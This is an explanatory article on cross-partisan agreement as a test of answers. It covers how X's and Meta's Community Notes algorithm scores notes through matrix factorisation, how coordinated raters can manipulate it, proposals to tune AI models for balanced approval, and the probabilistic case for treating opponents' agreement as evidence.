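# Cross-partisan agreement as a test of correct answers

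## What it means to test an answer by cross-partisan agreement

Cross-partisan agreement occurs when people from groups that usually disagree accept the same answer. It serves as a test on disputed questions that no authority can settle to everyone's satisfaction. The best-known user of the test is X, formerly Twitter, through its Community Notes feature. Volunteers write short corrections for posts that may mislead, and X shows a correction to the public only when volunteers with a record of disagreeing with each other rate it as helpful. Meta applies a similar rule on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Researchers have also proposed grading and training AI models by the same standard.

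The test is meant for cases where someone must mark an answer right or wrong while the public is still arguing about it. For example, a platform has to decide whether to correct a post about vaccines, and a company training a chatbot has to decide which of two replies about immigration scores higher. They usually ask experts. *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), an interview with the team behind the feature, describes three problems the team saw with this in 2019. Reviews by company staff or professional fact-checkers often took days, small teams could cover few claims, and many users did not want a technology or media company to rule on what was misleading. More staff would help with speed and scale but not with distrust. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), Twitter's technical account of the system, cites survey data in which about 70% of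 Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour one side. That figure doesn't show that the fact-checkers were biased, but it does measure trust, and a correction has little effect if much of its audience dismisses it.

A vote avoids the complaint that an elite decides, but people can still object that the result depends on who votes. If one party has more users on a platform, its members win every vote that splits along party lines, and an organised group can swing the result by voting in large numbers. In its 2021 launch statement, Twitter treated control by "a simple majority" as something to avoid, Verdict reported.

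### The proposal

In this test, groups of raters who have usually disagreed judge a set of candidate answers to a question. An answer is accepted only if enough people in each group approve of it. Whoever applies the rule still has to choose how to find the groups, what to ask the raters and how much approval is enough. Community Notes' algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings instead of using fixed groups.

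Testing an answer by cross-partisan agreement can give a very different result from a vote. Suppose 100 people rate two answers to the same question. Eighty belong to a large group, and 20 belong to a small group that usually disagrees with it.

| | Large group (80 people) | Small group (20 people) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80 accept (100%) | 4 accept (20%) | 84% |
| Answer B | 56 accept (70%) | 14 accept (70%) | 70% |

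Under a majority rule, A wins by 84 votes to 70. It would also meet the 84% supermajority that Twitter required in its first version. Under a rule that requires 60% approval in each group, A fails and B passes. This rule protects the small group but also gives it a partisan veto. Every answer needs approval from 12 of the group's 20 members, so nine people can block an answer that the other 91 accept. The table also doesn't show which answer is true. If the question is factual and the large group is right, the two-group rule rejects the correct answer.

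Meta (2025) gave a smaller example when it asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, for advice on expanding the programme. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as unhelpful. Meta does not publish the notes, because the two people who agree have never disagreed before. When all three later rate a new note as helpful, Meta is more likely to publish it, because Maria had disagreed with the other two. Meta therefore combines the number of "helpful" ratings and a measure of whether they come from people who previously disagreed into a single score.

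This approach is generally called bridging, which means ranking items by their support across opposed groups instead of by their total support. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use the word more broadly, for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. They treat "diverse approval", or approval from people who would normally disagree with an item's author, as one promising signal of bridging in this broader sense.

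Cross-partisan agreement is also easy to confuse with unanimity, equal airtime and neutrality. It is weaker than unanimity, since answer B passes with 30 people against it. It depends on how people receive a text, whereas equal airtime is a rule about what the text contains. A writer can give each side one paragraph and still lose one side's approval, for instance by choosing weak arguments for it. Neutrality is closer, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal to answer may have no political slant and yet win less approval than another answer could. Conversely, a text can take a side in a dispute and still win cross-partisan agreement. A note stating that a bombing video is two years old contradicts whoever posted it as current, but Baxter reports that people who disagree on most things can often agree on such notes.

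### Three readings of the criterion

People who recommend the test mean different things by it. Some of their writing suggests that agreement makes an answer correct, some that agreement is evidence that the answer is correct, and some only that agreement should decide what to publish.

On the definition reading, an answer is correct because the opposed groups accept it, and no further fact could show it to be wrong. Stray (2025) comes close to this in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* when he writes that approval from each side "defines an empirical ground truth". But he is defining the best default answer to a controversial question. He would ask raters whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, and they can say yes without believing every claim in it. The reading fails as a definition of factual truth because it would make a prejudice correct whenever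 the opposed groups shared it. Ovadya and Thorburn observe that some people on the left and some on the right probably do share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority.

On the more modest evidence reading, an answer is true or false regardless of what the raters think, and acceptance by opponents raises the probability that it is true. Jay Baxter, the engineer who first led work on the algorithm, takes this view in the interview with him and his colleagues. He says that people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. Ovadya and Thorburn are more careful, writing that diverse approval is "thought to correlate with accuracy". They also warn that it requires only a positive reaction, possibly in spite of substantive disagreement. A rater who approves of a note for its polite tone, for example, has supplied no evidence about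 its content. Whether agreement is a sign of truth therefore has to be tested empirically, and the result may differ between kinds of question.

On the publication reading, agreement determines which notes to show, and a note that isn't shown may still be true. Keith Coleman, the product head, asks in the same interview whether there is any point in showing a correct note that will not inform people. He adds that such a note might do damage if readers find it unfair and come to trust the whole system less. The labels in the 2022 version of the algorithm fit this reading. A note could be labeled helpful, not helpful, or needing more ratings, and the last label is not a judgment of the note.

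The difference affects what readers can infer from a missing note. Elon Musk, X's owner, has called the platform the "best source of truth on the internet", according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). That claim depends on the evidence reading and also requires most true corrections to appear. Coleman's defence of withholding some correct notes fits the publication reading, under which a post without a note may still be false. Readers who treat a missing note as a sign that a post is sound are making an understandable mistake.

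### Factual questions and value questions

"Is the climate warming?" is a factual question that temperature measurements help answer, and the answer would be the same if every rater changed their mind. Whether carbon should be taxed is at least partly a question of values, because two people can accept all the same measurements and still disagree about how to weigh present costs against future harm.

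On a factual question, cross-partisan agreement can at most be evidence that an answer is correct, and it is poor evidence if one group has been badly misinformed. On a value question, there may be no independently correct answer, but agreement can show that both camps accept how a reply treated them. Stray and colleagues explicitly limit their standard to policy questions driven by values. They include questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?" and exclude ones like "is climate change occurring?"

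Most real questions involve both facts and values. The case for a carbon tax depends partly on how much it would cut emissions, which is a matter of fact. Stray tests his standard on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, a question that combines disputed events, a legal definition and moral judgement. Both camps could approve equally of an answer that misstates an event.

Raters' judgements of fact may also partly express their values. In surveys that Twitter ran to evaluate its notes, Wojcik and colleagues asked people both whether a tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with its main claim. The two responses were only moderately correlated (r = 0.45), and less so among people who had seen a note (r = 0.29). The researchers speculate that some people accept a correction to the specific claim but still call the tweet accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

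### Precision and coverage

Two measures describe how well an acceptance rule does on questions that have correct answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Coverage, usually called recall in machine learning, is the share of correct answers that get accepted. Suppose volunteers propose 200 notes, of which 120 are correct, and a platform publishes 20, of which 18 are correct. Precision is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and coverage is 18 out of 120, or 15%. Someone who checks only the published notes will see the high precision but miss the 102 correct notes the platform didn't publish.

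A stricter rule usually raises precision and lowers coverage. Wojcik and colleagues write that Twitter's team valued precision over recall because showing low-quality notes would put the community and the company's reputation at risk.

The share of proposed notes that a platform publishes is a third quantity, easily mistaken for coverage. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* puts it at about 6% on Meta's platforms and, from one study, 8.3% on X. Many of the unpublished notes may not have merited publication, so these percentages do not measure coverage, but they do limit it. If half of the notes proposed to Meta were correct and Meta published 6% of all proposed notes, coverage could be at most 12%. That calculation also leaves out correct notes that nobody wrote. Coleman says his team does not know how many posts could have a note that people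 who disagree would find helpful, though it would like to.

### From Birdwatch to AI answers

Online platforms used approval across divides to sort contributions before Community Notes did. Before Australia's 2013 federal election, a discussion site called YourView gave participants credibility scores that depended mainly on how much support their comments drew from people who disagreed with them. Polis, an open-source consultation tool that Taiwan has used to help make digital policy, groups participants by their votes and highlights statements with support in every group.

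Twitter began its pilot, then called Birdwatch, in the United States on 25 January 2021. Coleman wrote that notes would eventually appear on tweets when there was "consensus from a broad and diverse set of contributors", according to Inquirer's *Twitter unveils 'community-driven' effort to fight misinformation*. Fact-checkers had doubts. Poynter (2021) quoted Peter Cunliffe-Jones, an adviser to the International Fact-Checking Network, as remarking that agreeing on what counts as misinformation is hard even within one community. The first algorithm required only that 84% of ratings be "helpful" and did not measure diversity. Outside researchers noted that coordinated raters could abuse it.

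The team then compared bridging algorithms with the supermajority rule. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw a note selected by the supermajority rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 41% for notes selected by the bridging algorithm. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Republicans about ten points more. However, the company was testing its own product, and the team used the same survey to choose the algorithm, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's performance. A second survey in April 2022, with new notes, found a reduction of 26%, though it included notes that scored too low for publication.

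Twitter extended the feature to all of the United States in October 2022, the month Musk bought the company, and to the rest of the world that December. By then it was called Community Notes. In June 2025 CJR described another test at X that would highlight ordinary posts that people on opposite sides both like.

Meta followed on 7 January 2025, announcing that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and move to notes, at first using X's open-source algorithm. In September 2026 it started tests in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. The company reported more than 1.4 million contributors, over 50,000 notes and 200 million people in the United States who had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that such numbers are little evidence of effectiveness. None of them measures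 precision or coverage. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, concluded that the notes caught politicians but were not always fact checks.

The researchers Ovadya and Thorburn suggested in 2023 that bridging could extend to systems that generate text. In February 2025 Stray proposed "maximum equal approval", meaning the answer with the most approval among those that both sides approve of equally. He also suggested training a model to predict what each side would approve and using its predictions to tune AI systems to write answers that pass the test. The subject became more pressing in July 2025, when the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and AI companies began tuning their models against their own neutrality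 tests. By May 2026 Stray and colleagues had collected ratings of AI responses from 7,434 Americans on 20 disputed policy issues.

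## How Community Notes measures agreement between raters who usually disagree

X publishes a note only if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. X uses software to quantify "enough" and "different" from past ratings, without asking contributors about their politics.

### Who writes and who rates

A contributor needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match the status the notes eventually receive. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, puts the requirement at five matching ratings.

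Community Notes had about 1.1 million enrolled contributors in March 2025, of whom 405,000 could write notes, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025). Just 1% of those 405,000 people wrote 31.2% of all notes. AI accounts have also written notes since late 2025, and wrote 7.4% of notes over seven months, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. People still rate the AI-written notes.

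Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software records 1, 0.5 or 0. The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and nearly every cell is empty. Wojcik and colleagues report that in the first 45 weeks of the pilot, the average note had ten ratings and the median note had four. The software therefore leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have given fewer than ten.

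### The model

The software looks for a set of numbers that reproduces the filled cells as closely as possible. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = global baseline + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global baseline reflects how readily raters in general choose "helpful". Each rater also has a leniency value, which is high for someone who approves of most notes. The rater's factor and the note's factor represent viewpoint, and their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The note intercept is the support for a note that the baseline, its raters' leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain.

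Every hour, the software adjusts all the numbers together, in small steps that shrink the gap between predicted and actual ratings. It does this without any data on which raters are on the left or right. Raters who keep agreeing with each other end up with similar factors, because similar factors make their ratings easier to predict. This kind of model is called matrix factorisation. In the United States the factor roughly tracks left and right, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that it follows the main political divide in all 13 countries they compared.

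The model gives each rater and each note only one factor, so it can represent disagreement along only one dimension. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second factor, the prediction error on ratings they had held back fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one factor, partly because it is easier to interpret, but expected to add more as the number of contributors grew.

This example shows how the intercept differs from an average. The baseline and every rater's leniency are zero, and the example omits regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that the next part explains. Raters on one side have a factor of +1, and those on the other have a factor of −1. Both sides rate note A at 0.7. The side with 80% of the raters rates note B at 0.9, and the other side rates it at 0.1.

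| | Side +1 (80% of raters) | Side −1 (20% of raters) | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For note B, the intercept plus the factor must equal 0.9, and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0.1, so the intercept is 0.5 and the factor is 0.4. Note B has the higher average but the lower intercept. The size of each side doesn't appear in the equations. If the side that likes note B supplied 95% of the raters, the note's average would rise to 0.86, but its intercept would still be 0.5.

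These intercepts are not on the same scale as X's publication threshold of 0.40, which both notes would pass. In the real model, the baseline and the raters' leniency account for part of every score, and regularisation shrinks the intercept fitted to the rest.

### Why the model explains support by viewpoint first

The example works because both sides rated both notes. Suppose instead that the +1 side rates a note at 0.9 and nobody on the other side rates it. The only equation is then intercept plus factor equals 0.9, which has infinitely many solutions. The ratings are equally consistent with an intercept of 0.9 and a factor of 0, which would mean that everyone likes the note, and with an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.9, which would mean that only one side does.

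Regularisation determines whether the model attributes support to the intercept or to the factor. The software minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty that grows with the square of each number in the model. Wojcik and colleagues set the weight of the penalty at 0.15 for the baseline, leniency and intercepts, and at 0.03 for the factors. The penalty for a given amount of support is therefore five times as large when the model assigns it to the intercept as when it assigns it to the factor.

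For the note that only one side has rated, an intercept of 0.15 and a factor of 0.75 reach 0.9 with the smallest penalty. That penalty is about 0.02, compared with about 0.12 if the intercept were the full 0.9. The note therefore gets little credit, and the model predicts that the other side would dislike it, although no one on that side has rated it.

If raters on the other side then also give the note 0.9, the factor can no longer explain its support. A larger factor raises the prediction for one side by as much as it lowers the prediction for the other, so only a higher intercept fits both sets of ratings. The intercept therefore measures support that viewpoint doesn't explain. Because of the penalty, a lack of ratings from the other side counts much like disapproval. The penalty is heavier on intercepts because the team prefers precision to coverage.

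### Thresholds and added checks

In the 2022 version, a note got Helpful status if its intercept was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful status if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. *Community Notes by X* describes a later version that adds many conditions but keeps 0.40 as the normal threshold for Helpful status.

Community Notes runs its model twice, and the second run uses ratings only from raters who qualify. After the first run, the software gives notes provisional labels and calculates how often each rater's early ratings matched them. *Contributor scores*, a page of X's Community Notes documentation, requires a match rate of at least 0.66, at least ten ratings, and an adequate record for any notes the rater has written. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. To stop people from building a good record by copying, the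 2022 version counted only ratings they gave before a note's label was public.

The explainer's author objects that this asks people both to rate honestly and to predict what others will say. These aims do conflict, but the scoring rule limits the conflict. A note that splits the two sides usually stays in the "needs more ratings" category, where ratings don't affect anyone's record. Raters lose influence if they often dissent on notes that most others agree about. Some of them are careless or malicious, and some may have noticed an error that both sides missed.

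According to the explainer, a note's viewpoint factor must also stay within a limit, to further guard against one-sided notes. Raters can attach tags that say what is wrong with a note, and if enough of them choose the same negative tag, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50. If raters from both sides agree that a note is harassment or abuse, everyone who rated it helpful loses standing. The software also repeats the estimation with invented raters who give extreme ratings, to see how far a note's intercept moves. X uses the highest resulting value to decide Not Helpful status, and the explainer's author believes, without being certain, that it uses the lowest to decide Helpful status. If so, a note with only a few ratings will often fall short of Helpful status.

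In February 2025 X added another rule to catch notes that raters widely consider unhelpful, and in March it began to give notes on certain topics more time when the model for that topic has too few ratings for a confident result. The core model still largely determines which notes reach Helpful status. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reran it alone on the public data and compared random pairs of notes, one that had reached Helpful status and one that had not. The Helpful note had the higher intercept in about 92% of pairs.

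### Two other ways to score agreement

Wojcik and colleagues note that Polis, a consultation tool, ranks statements by "group-informed consensus". This score is the product of the levels of support in each cluster of participants. A simpler rule scores an answer by its approval in the group that likes it least. One reader of the LessWrong explainer suggested a similar rule for the forum's own comments, counting each side's votes separately and sorting by the smaller count.

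The three methods can rank the same notes differently. Each rating in the table below stands for the share of a side that approves of the note. The table uses the same simplifications as the earlier example and adds a note C, which everyone on one side approves of and most of the other side rejects.

| | Side 1 | Side 2 | Intercept | Product | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
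| Note B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Note C | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With two equal and opposite factors, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides. High approval from one side can therefore offset low approval from the other, and note C scores higher than note A even though most of side 2 rejects it. The product and the lowest-group rule both rank note A first, but the product still lets one side's approval partly offset the other's. If side 2's approval of note C rose to 0.50, note C's product would be 0.50 and it would overtake note A, while the lowest-group rule would still rank note A first, by 0.70 to 0.50.

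The methods also differ in how much power they give one side to block a note. If everyone on one side approves and no one on the other does, the product and the lowest-group score are both zero, but the intercept is 0.5. X's limit on the viewpoint factor partly offsets this leniency, since a note with a high intercept can still fail for being too one-sided.

Each method also depends on an assumption about who the sides are. To calculate its score, Polis has to put each participant in one cluster, even someone whose views fall between two. The score also changes with the number of clusters. A statement with 70% support in every cluster scores 0.49 with two clusters and 0.17 with five, so scores are hard to compare between consultations.

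The lowest-group rule can use groups that people declare or groups that software infers, but someone has to decide which groups count. An early project on Twitter used self-reported Democrats and Republicans to rank users whose tweets were liked by members of both parties, which gave independents no say. Every group also has equal power, whatever its size. If a group has five raters, one changed vote moves its approval by 20 percentage points and can move the final score by as much.

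Community Notes places raters on a continuous scale, so it doesn't have to divide them into groups. A rater with a factor near zero has little effect on a note's estimated viewpoint, while a strongly partisan rater has a large effect. But the method assumes that a single scale captures the disagreement that matters. In a country divided mainly between left and right, a linguistic minority might include people from both sides. A note about that minority could win approval across the scale and have a high intercept even if most of the minority rejected it. A method based on clusters might catch the problem, but only if the minority's votes were distinctive enough to form a cluster.

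### What happens after a note appears

Raters can keep rating a note after X displays it, and the software keeps rescoring it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost Helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by accounts with many followers. Notes about science or the economy were less likely to disappear.

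To see why, the researchers looked at ratings from the four hours before and after display. They sorted raters by how closely their past ratings resembled those of the note's author. The number of ratings rose by 39.3% when a note appeared, and by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared. Raters similar to the author became more favourable, while dissimilar raters became less favourable, especially towards the notes that later disappeared. Dissimilar raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period, but when the researchers reran the algorithm without them, the scores of the disappeared notes rose the most.

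Chuai and colleagues conclude that a note's disappearance reflects polarised or strategic rating more than poor quality. There is some evidence for this, since dissimilar raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. But the rerun is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a note's critics will usually raise its score, and the test is meant to measure agreement among dissimilar raters. The researchers also judged quality by the websites a note cited and did not check the notes themselves. Some notes may have qualified because a few early ratings happened to be favourable, then failed once they were displayed and more people rated them. For those notes, the later status is more reliable. Chuai and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish between individual bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and coordination.

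Some of the downvoting is certainly organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached Helpful status in about three hours. The operator of a Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. It lost the status about a day later, though the timing doesn't prove that the appeal was the cause. Journalists at the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other appeals from that channel and another.

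X has tried to reduce these reversals by waiting longer before it displays a note. Until March 2025, it used a statistical model to predict which notes would lose Helpful status and held those back for 30 minutes. It now holds every note for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies, and doubtful ones for up to 180 minutes. Contributors can preview and rate the note during the wait. The prediction is based on how the ratings divide between raters with positive, neutral and negative factors. Later in March, X added two more inputs: sudden bursts of ratings and the ratings of other notes on the same post. After the wait, X uses the core model to decide the note's status, as before.

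The change makes some notes slower to appear. X previously set the prediction model to delay no more than 25% of the notes that would eventually settle as Helpful, and it raised that limit to 60%. The 30.2% figure predates the change, so a smaller share of notes may now disappear.

### How much a few raters can change

The model gives each rater a leniency score and a factor, but it doesn't limit how many notes one person can rate. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, up to December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings. The most active raters also returned to posts by the same accounts far more often than they would have by chance.

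The most active raters were also more partisan. The researchers inferred each rater's leaning from the notes they rated helpful. Rating a note that corrects a Democrat's post as helpful, for example, counted as a sign of leaning Republican. On this measure, the most active tenth of raters split into two sharply separate groups, with more on the Republican side. However, a rater who approves of accurate corrections will appear partisan on this measure if one party's accounts receive more of those corrections in the posts that rater sees.

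Nudo and colleagues then removed the most active raters and ran X's published code again. Without the top ten raters, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes (about 3%) lost that status, and 7,768 notes lost Not Helpful status. After they removed the top 10,000, the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%. The paper describes those 10,000 as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is closer to 0.8%.

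In the simulations, ten people can affect thousands of published notes, even though the system is supposed to rest on broad agreement. This probably overstates what they could do on the live platform. X normally stops rescoring notes after 14 days, but the researchers lifted that lock so that every note could change. Very active raters also supply a lot of data, and removing the same number of ratings at random would change the status of some notes too. The simulations don't separate that loss of data from the influence of particular people. They also don't show that the influence is harmful, since the notes that lost Helpful status had depended on these raters to get published.

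### Coordinated raters

The partisan veto seems to make it easier for a group to block a note than to publish a bad one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the algorithm on simulated raters and notes. When 5% to 20% of the raters acted in bad faith, they could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The result depends on how realistic the simulated raters are, but it is consistent with a design that errs toward leaving notes out.

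*Gaming Consensus*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows that manipulation can also work in the other direction. The software estimates a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, so coordinated accounts can vote in ways that make them look like opponents who have come to agree. Using historical data from the live system, the researchers found that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could cross the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings. They also proved that a "not helpful" rating can, in unusual cases, raise a note's score, because each rating affects the note's estimated viewpoint as well as its intercept.

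This is a more basic problem than vote-stuffing, because the bridging model cannot independently confirm that the opponents whose support it requires are real. However, the 10.7% figure is an upper estimate of what an attack could achieve, not a count of actual attacks, and it applies to the core model without the checks against abuse and coordinated groups that X and Meta add.

The researchers developed protections against this simulated consensus and deployed them in X's algorithm, but the paper's summary does not describe them. Community Notes has separately announced a check that compares the score of a note about to become Helpful with its score among randomly sampled raters. Organised groups can choose which notes to rate but cannot easily control who is sampled, so a large gap between the two scores is a useful warning sign. The announcement does not establish whether this check is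 one of the protections in *Gaming Consensus*.

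## When agreement between opponents is evidence of truth

Suppose every rater is genuine and nobody coordinates. It is still not obvious why a claim that two opposed groups accept should be more likely to be true than a claim that only one of them accepts, since two careless groups can agree by accident. The argument that it is more likely to be true needs four premises:

1. Responsiveness: each side is at least somewhat more likely to accept a claim if the claim is true.
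2. Opposite leanings: each side's mistakes favour that side, so it accepts too many convenient claims and rejects too many inconvenient ones.
3. Independence: apart from these leanings, the two sides' mistakes are unrelated.
4. Truth as the subject: raters judge whether the claim is true, and ignore whether it is polite or useful.

If all four hold, people will be reluctant to accept a false claim that suits their opponents, and whatever misled their opponents won't mislead them too. They will be just as reluctant to accept a true claim that suits their opponents, but the evidence will support it.

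### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A claim suits side A and embarrasses side B. Side A endorses 90% of such claims when they are true and 60% when they are false. Side B endorses 50% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The example assumes independence, so both sides endorse 45% of true claims (0.9 × 0.5) and 3% of false ones (0.6 × 0.05).

Joint endorsement is therefore 15 times as common for true claims as for false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 15. Learning of the endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 15, so even odds become 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

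Now suppose side B becomes stricter and endorses only 10% of true claims and 1% of false ones. The table shows how often each result occurs before and after the change.

| Who endorses | True claims | False claims | Ratio | True claims, B hardened | False claims, B hardened | Ratio, B hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45% | 3% | 15 | 9% | 0.6% | 15 |
| Only A | 45% | 57% | 0.79 | 81% | 59.4% | 1.36 |
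| Only B | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 1% | 0.4% | 2.5 |
| Neither | 5% | 38% | 0.13 | 9% | 39.6% | 0.23 |

Joint endorsement is still equally strong evidence that a claim is true, because B's rates of endorsing true and false claims fell by the same factor. But the two sides now jointly endorse 9% of true claims, down from 45%.

The usual split, in which A endorses the claim and B doesn't, only moves a 50% probability that the claim is true to 44% before B hardens and to 58% afterwards. Rejection by both sides is stronger evidence, and it counts against the claim. A platform that reports only whether a claim passed doesn't distinguish between these failures. Failing to pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.57 before B hardens, which is weak evidence of falsehood, and 0.92 afterwards. Agreement can therefore be strong evidence of truth even when its absence is almost no evidence of falsehood.

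Precision also depends on the share of submitted claims that are true. With a ratio of 15, about 96% of accepted claims are true if 60% of submissions are true. If only 10% of submissions are true, precision falls to 63%, even though the raters are no less accurate.

### Why an opponent's concession counts for more than an opponent's objection

Philosophers who study disagreement ask what people should believe when someone equally good at judging a question reaches the opposite answer. On the equal weight view, they should think both answers equally likely. Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight watch many close horse races and name different winners. If each could reasonably favour her own answer every time, each could eventually conclude that she was the better judge just because they had disagreed so often. That would be absurd, because neither has checked any of the results. If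 the friends are equally reliable and neither leans towards a particular horse, their disagreement also gives an outsider no reason to change his odds between the two horses they named, because its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Political opponents, however, seldom regard each other as equally reliable. A woman who thinks her friend is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants won't expect him to be right about abortion. On the equal weight view, she may discount his disagreement, since it probably comes from the same errors. She has less reason to discount his agreement on a point that helps her side, because the errors she attributes to him would have led him to the opposite answer.

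### Do partisans respond to the truth at all?

It matters surprisingly little if A, the side that a claim suits, endorses whatever helps it. If A endorsed 90% of convenient claims whether or not they were true, its endorsement would be no evidence of truth, but the joint ratio would fall only from 15 to 10. Most of the evidence comes from B, the side that the claim doesn't suit. If B's endorsements had nothing to do with the truth, the joint ratio would be 1.5, the value of A's endorsement alone.

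A badly misinformed side can weaken the evidence from agreement more than an indifferent one. If B endorsed 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the joint ratio would be 0.75, and agreement would count slightly against a claim. The argument therefore needs evidence that the side that would prefer to say no can tell true claims from false ones on the kind of question at issue, rather than a general belief that people are reasonable.

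That evidence is hard to collect for someone who can't judge the answers. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five things a novice can examine when choosing between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. A test of cross-partisan agreement combines two of these, agreement and interests.

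Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best guide, because some claims that only an expert can assess today will later be easy for anyone to check. For example, hardly anyone can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but people there will be able to see for themselves on the day. Later events also settle some disputed claims, and researchers can then compare the outcomes with the earlier ratings to measure responsiveness on each topic.

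### Testimony against interest

Courts face a similar problem when they decide which second-hand statements to trust. American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. One exception covers statements that damage the speaker's interests. The Supreme Court explained in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) that people seldom say such things unless they have good reason to think them true. A New Jersey Courts report on evidence rules relies on the same reasoning.

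An endorsement from side B works like a statement against interest. To see how much B's leaning contributes, we can compare B before it hardened with a neutral group, C, that endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. These numbers are also invented. If half of all claims are true, the two groups are about equally accurate, with B judging 72.5% of claims correctly and C judging 70% correctly. But B's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 10, while C's has a ratio of 2. B makes most of its mistakes by rejecting true claims, so it is seldom wrong when it endorses a claim, but its rejections are weaker evidence than C's.

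Goldman cites a 1999 study in a medical journal as an example of interests that appear to affect conclusions. The study compared published research on new cancer drugs by source of funding. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may be due to companies choosing to study their most promising drugs. Still, a reader has more reason to take notice when a company's study finds against its own drug.

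An apparent concession may also serve the speaker's interests. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, quoted the committee that drafted the evidence rules, which warned that a suspect in custody who confesses and implicates someone else may be trying to win favour with the authorities. Partisans can have similar motives. Republican raters might welcome a correction of a Republican senator they want to lose a primary. A rater's viewpoint factor would not reveal this motive, because it contains no information about who gains from a particular note.

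Judges deal with the problem by examining the circumstances. The rule as the Supreme Court quoted it in *Williamson* also required corroboration for a confession that would clear the defendant. A rating system can't question its raters, but having many of them partly protects it, since a hidden motive matters only if many people on one side share it. If the claim hurts nobody, agreement is still ordinary corroboration. Two independent neutral groups like C would have a joint ratio of 4, which is useful but much weaker than 15.

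### Condorcet's theorem and independence

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting many judges is the jury theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. This happens because the share of correct votes in a larger group is less likely to fall below half by chance. With members who are right 60% of the time, a group of three reaches the correct answer about 65% of the time and a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

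Secret voting isn't enough to make votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence. If a convincing witness lies, 12 jurors may all convict an innocent defendant, and 12 more jurors would probably do the same.

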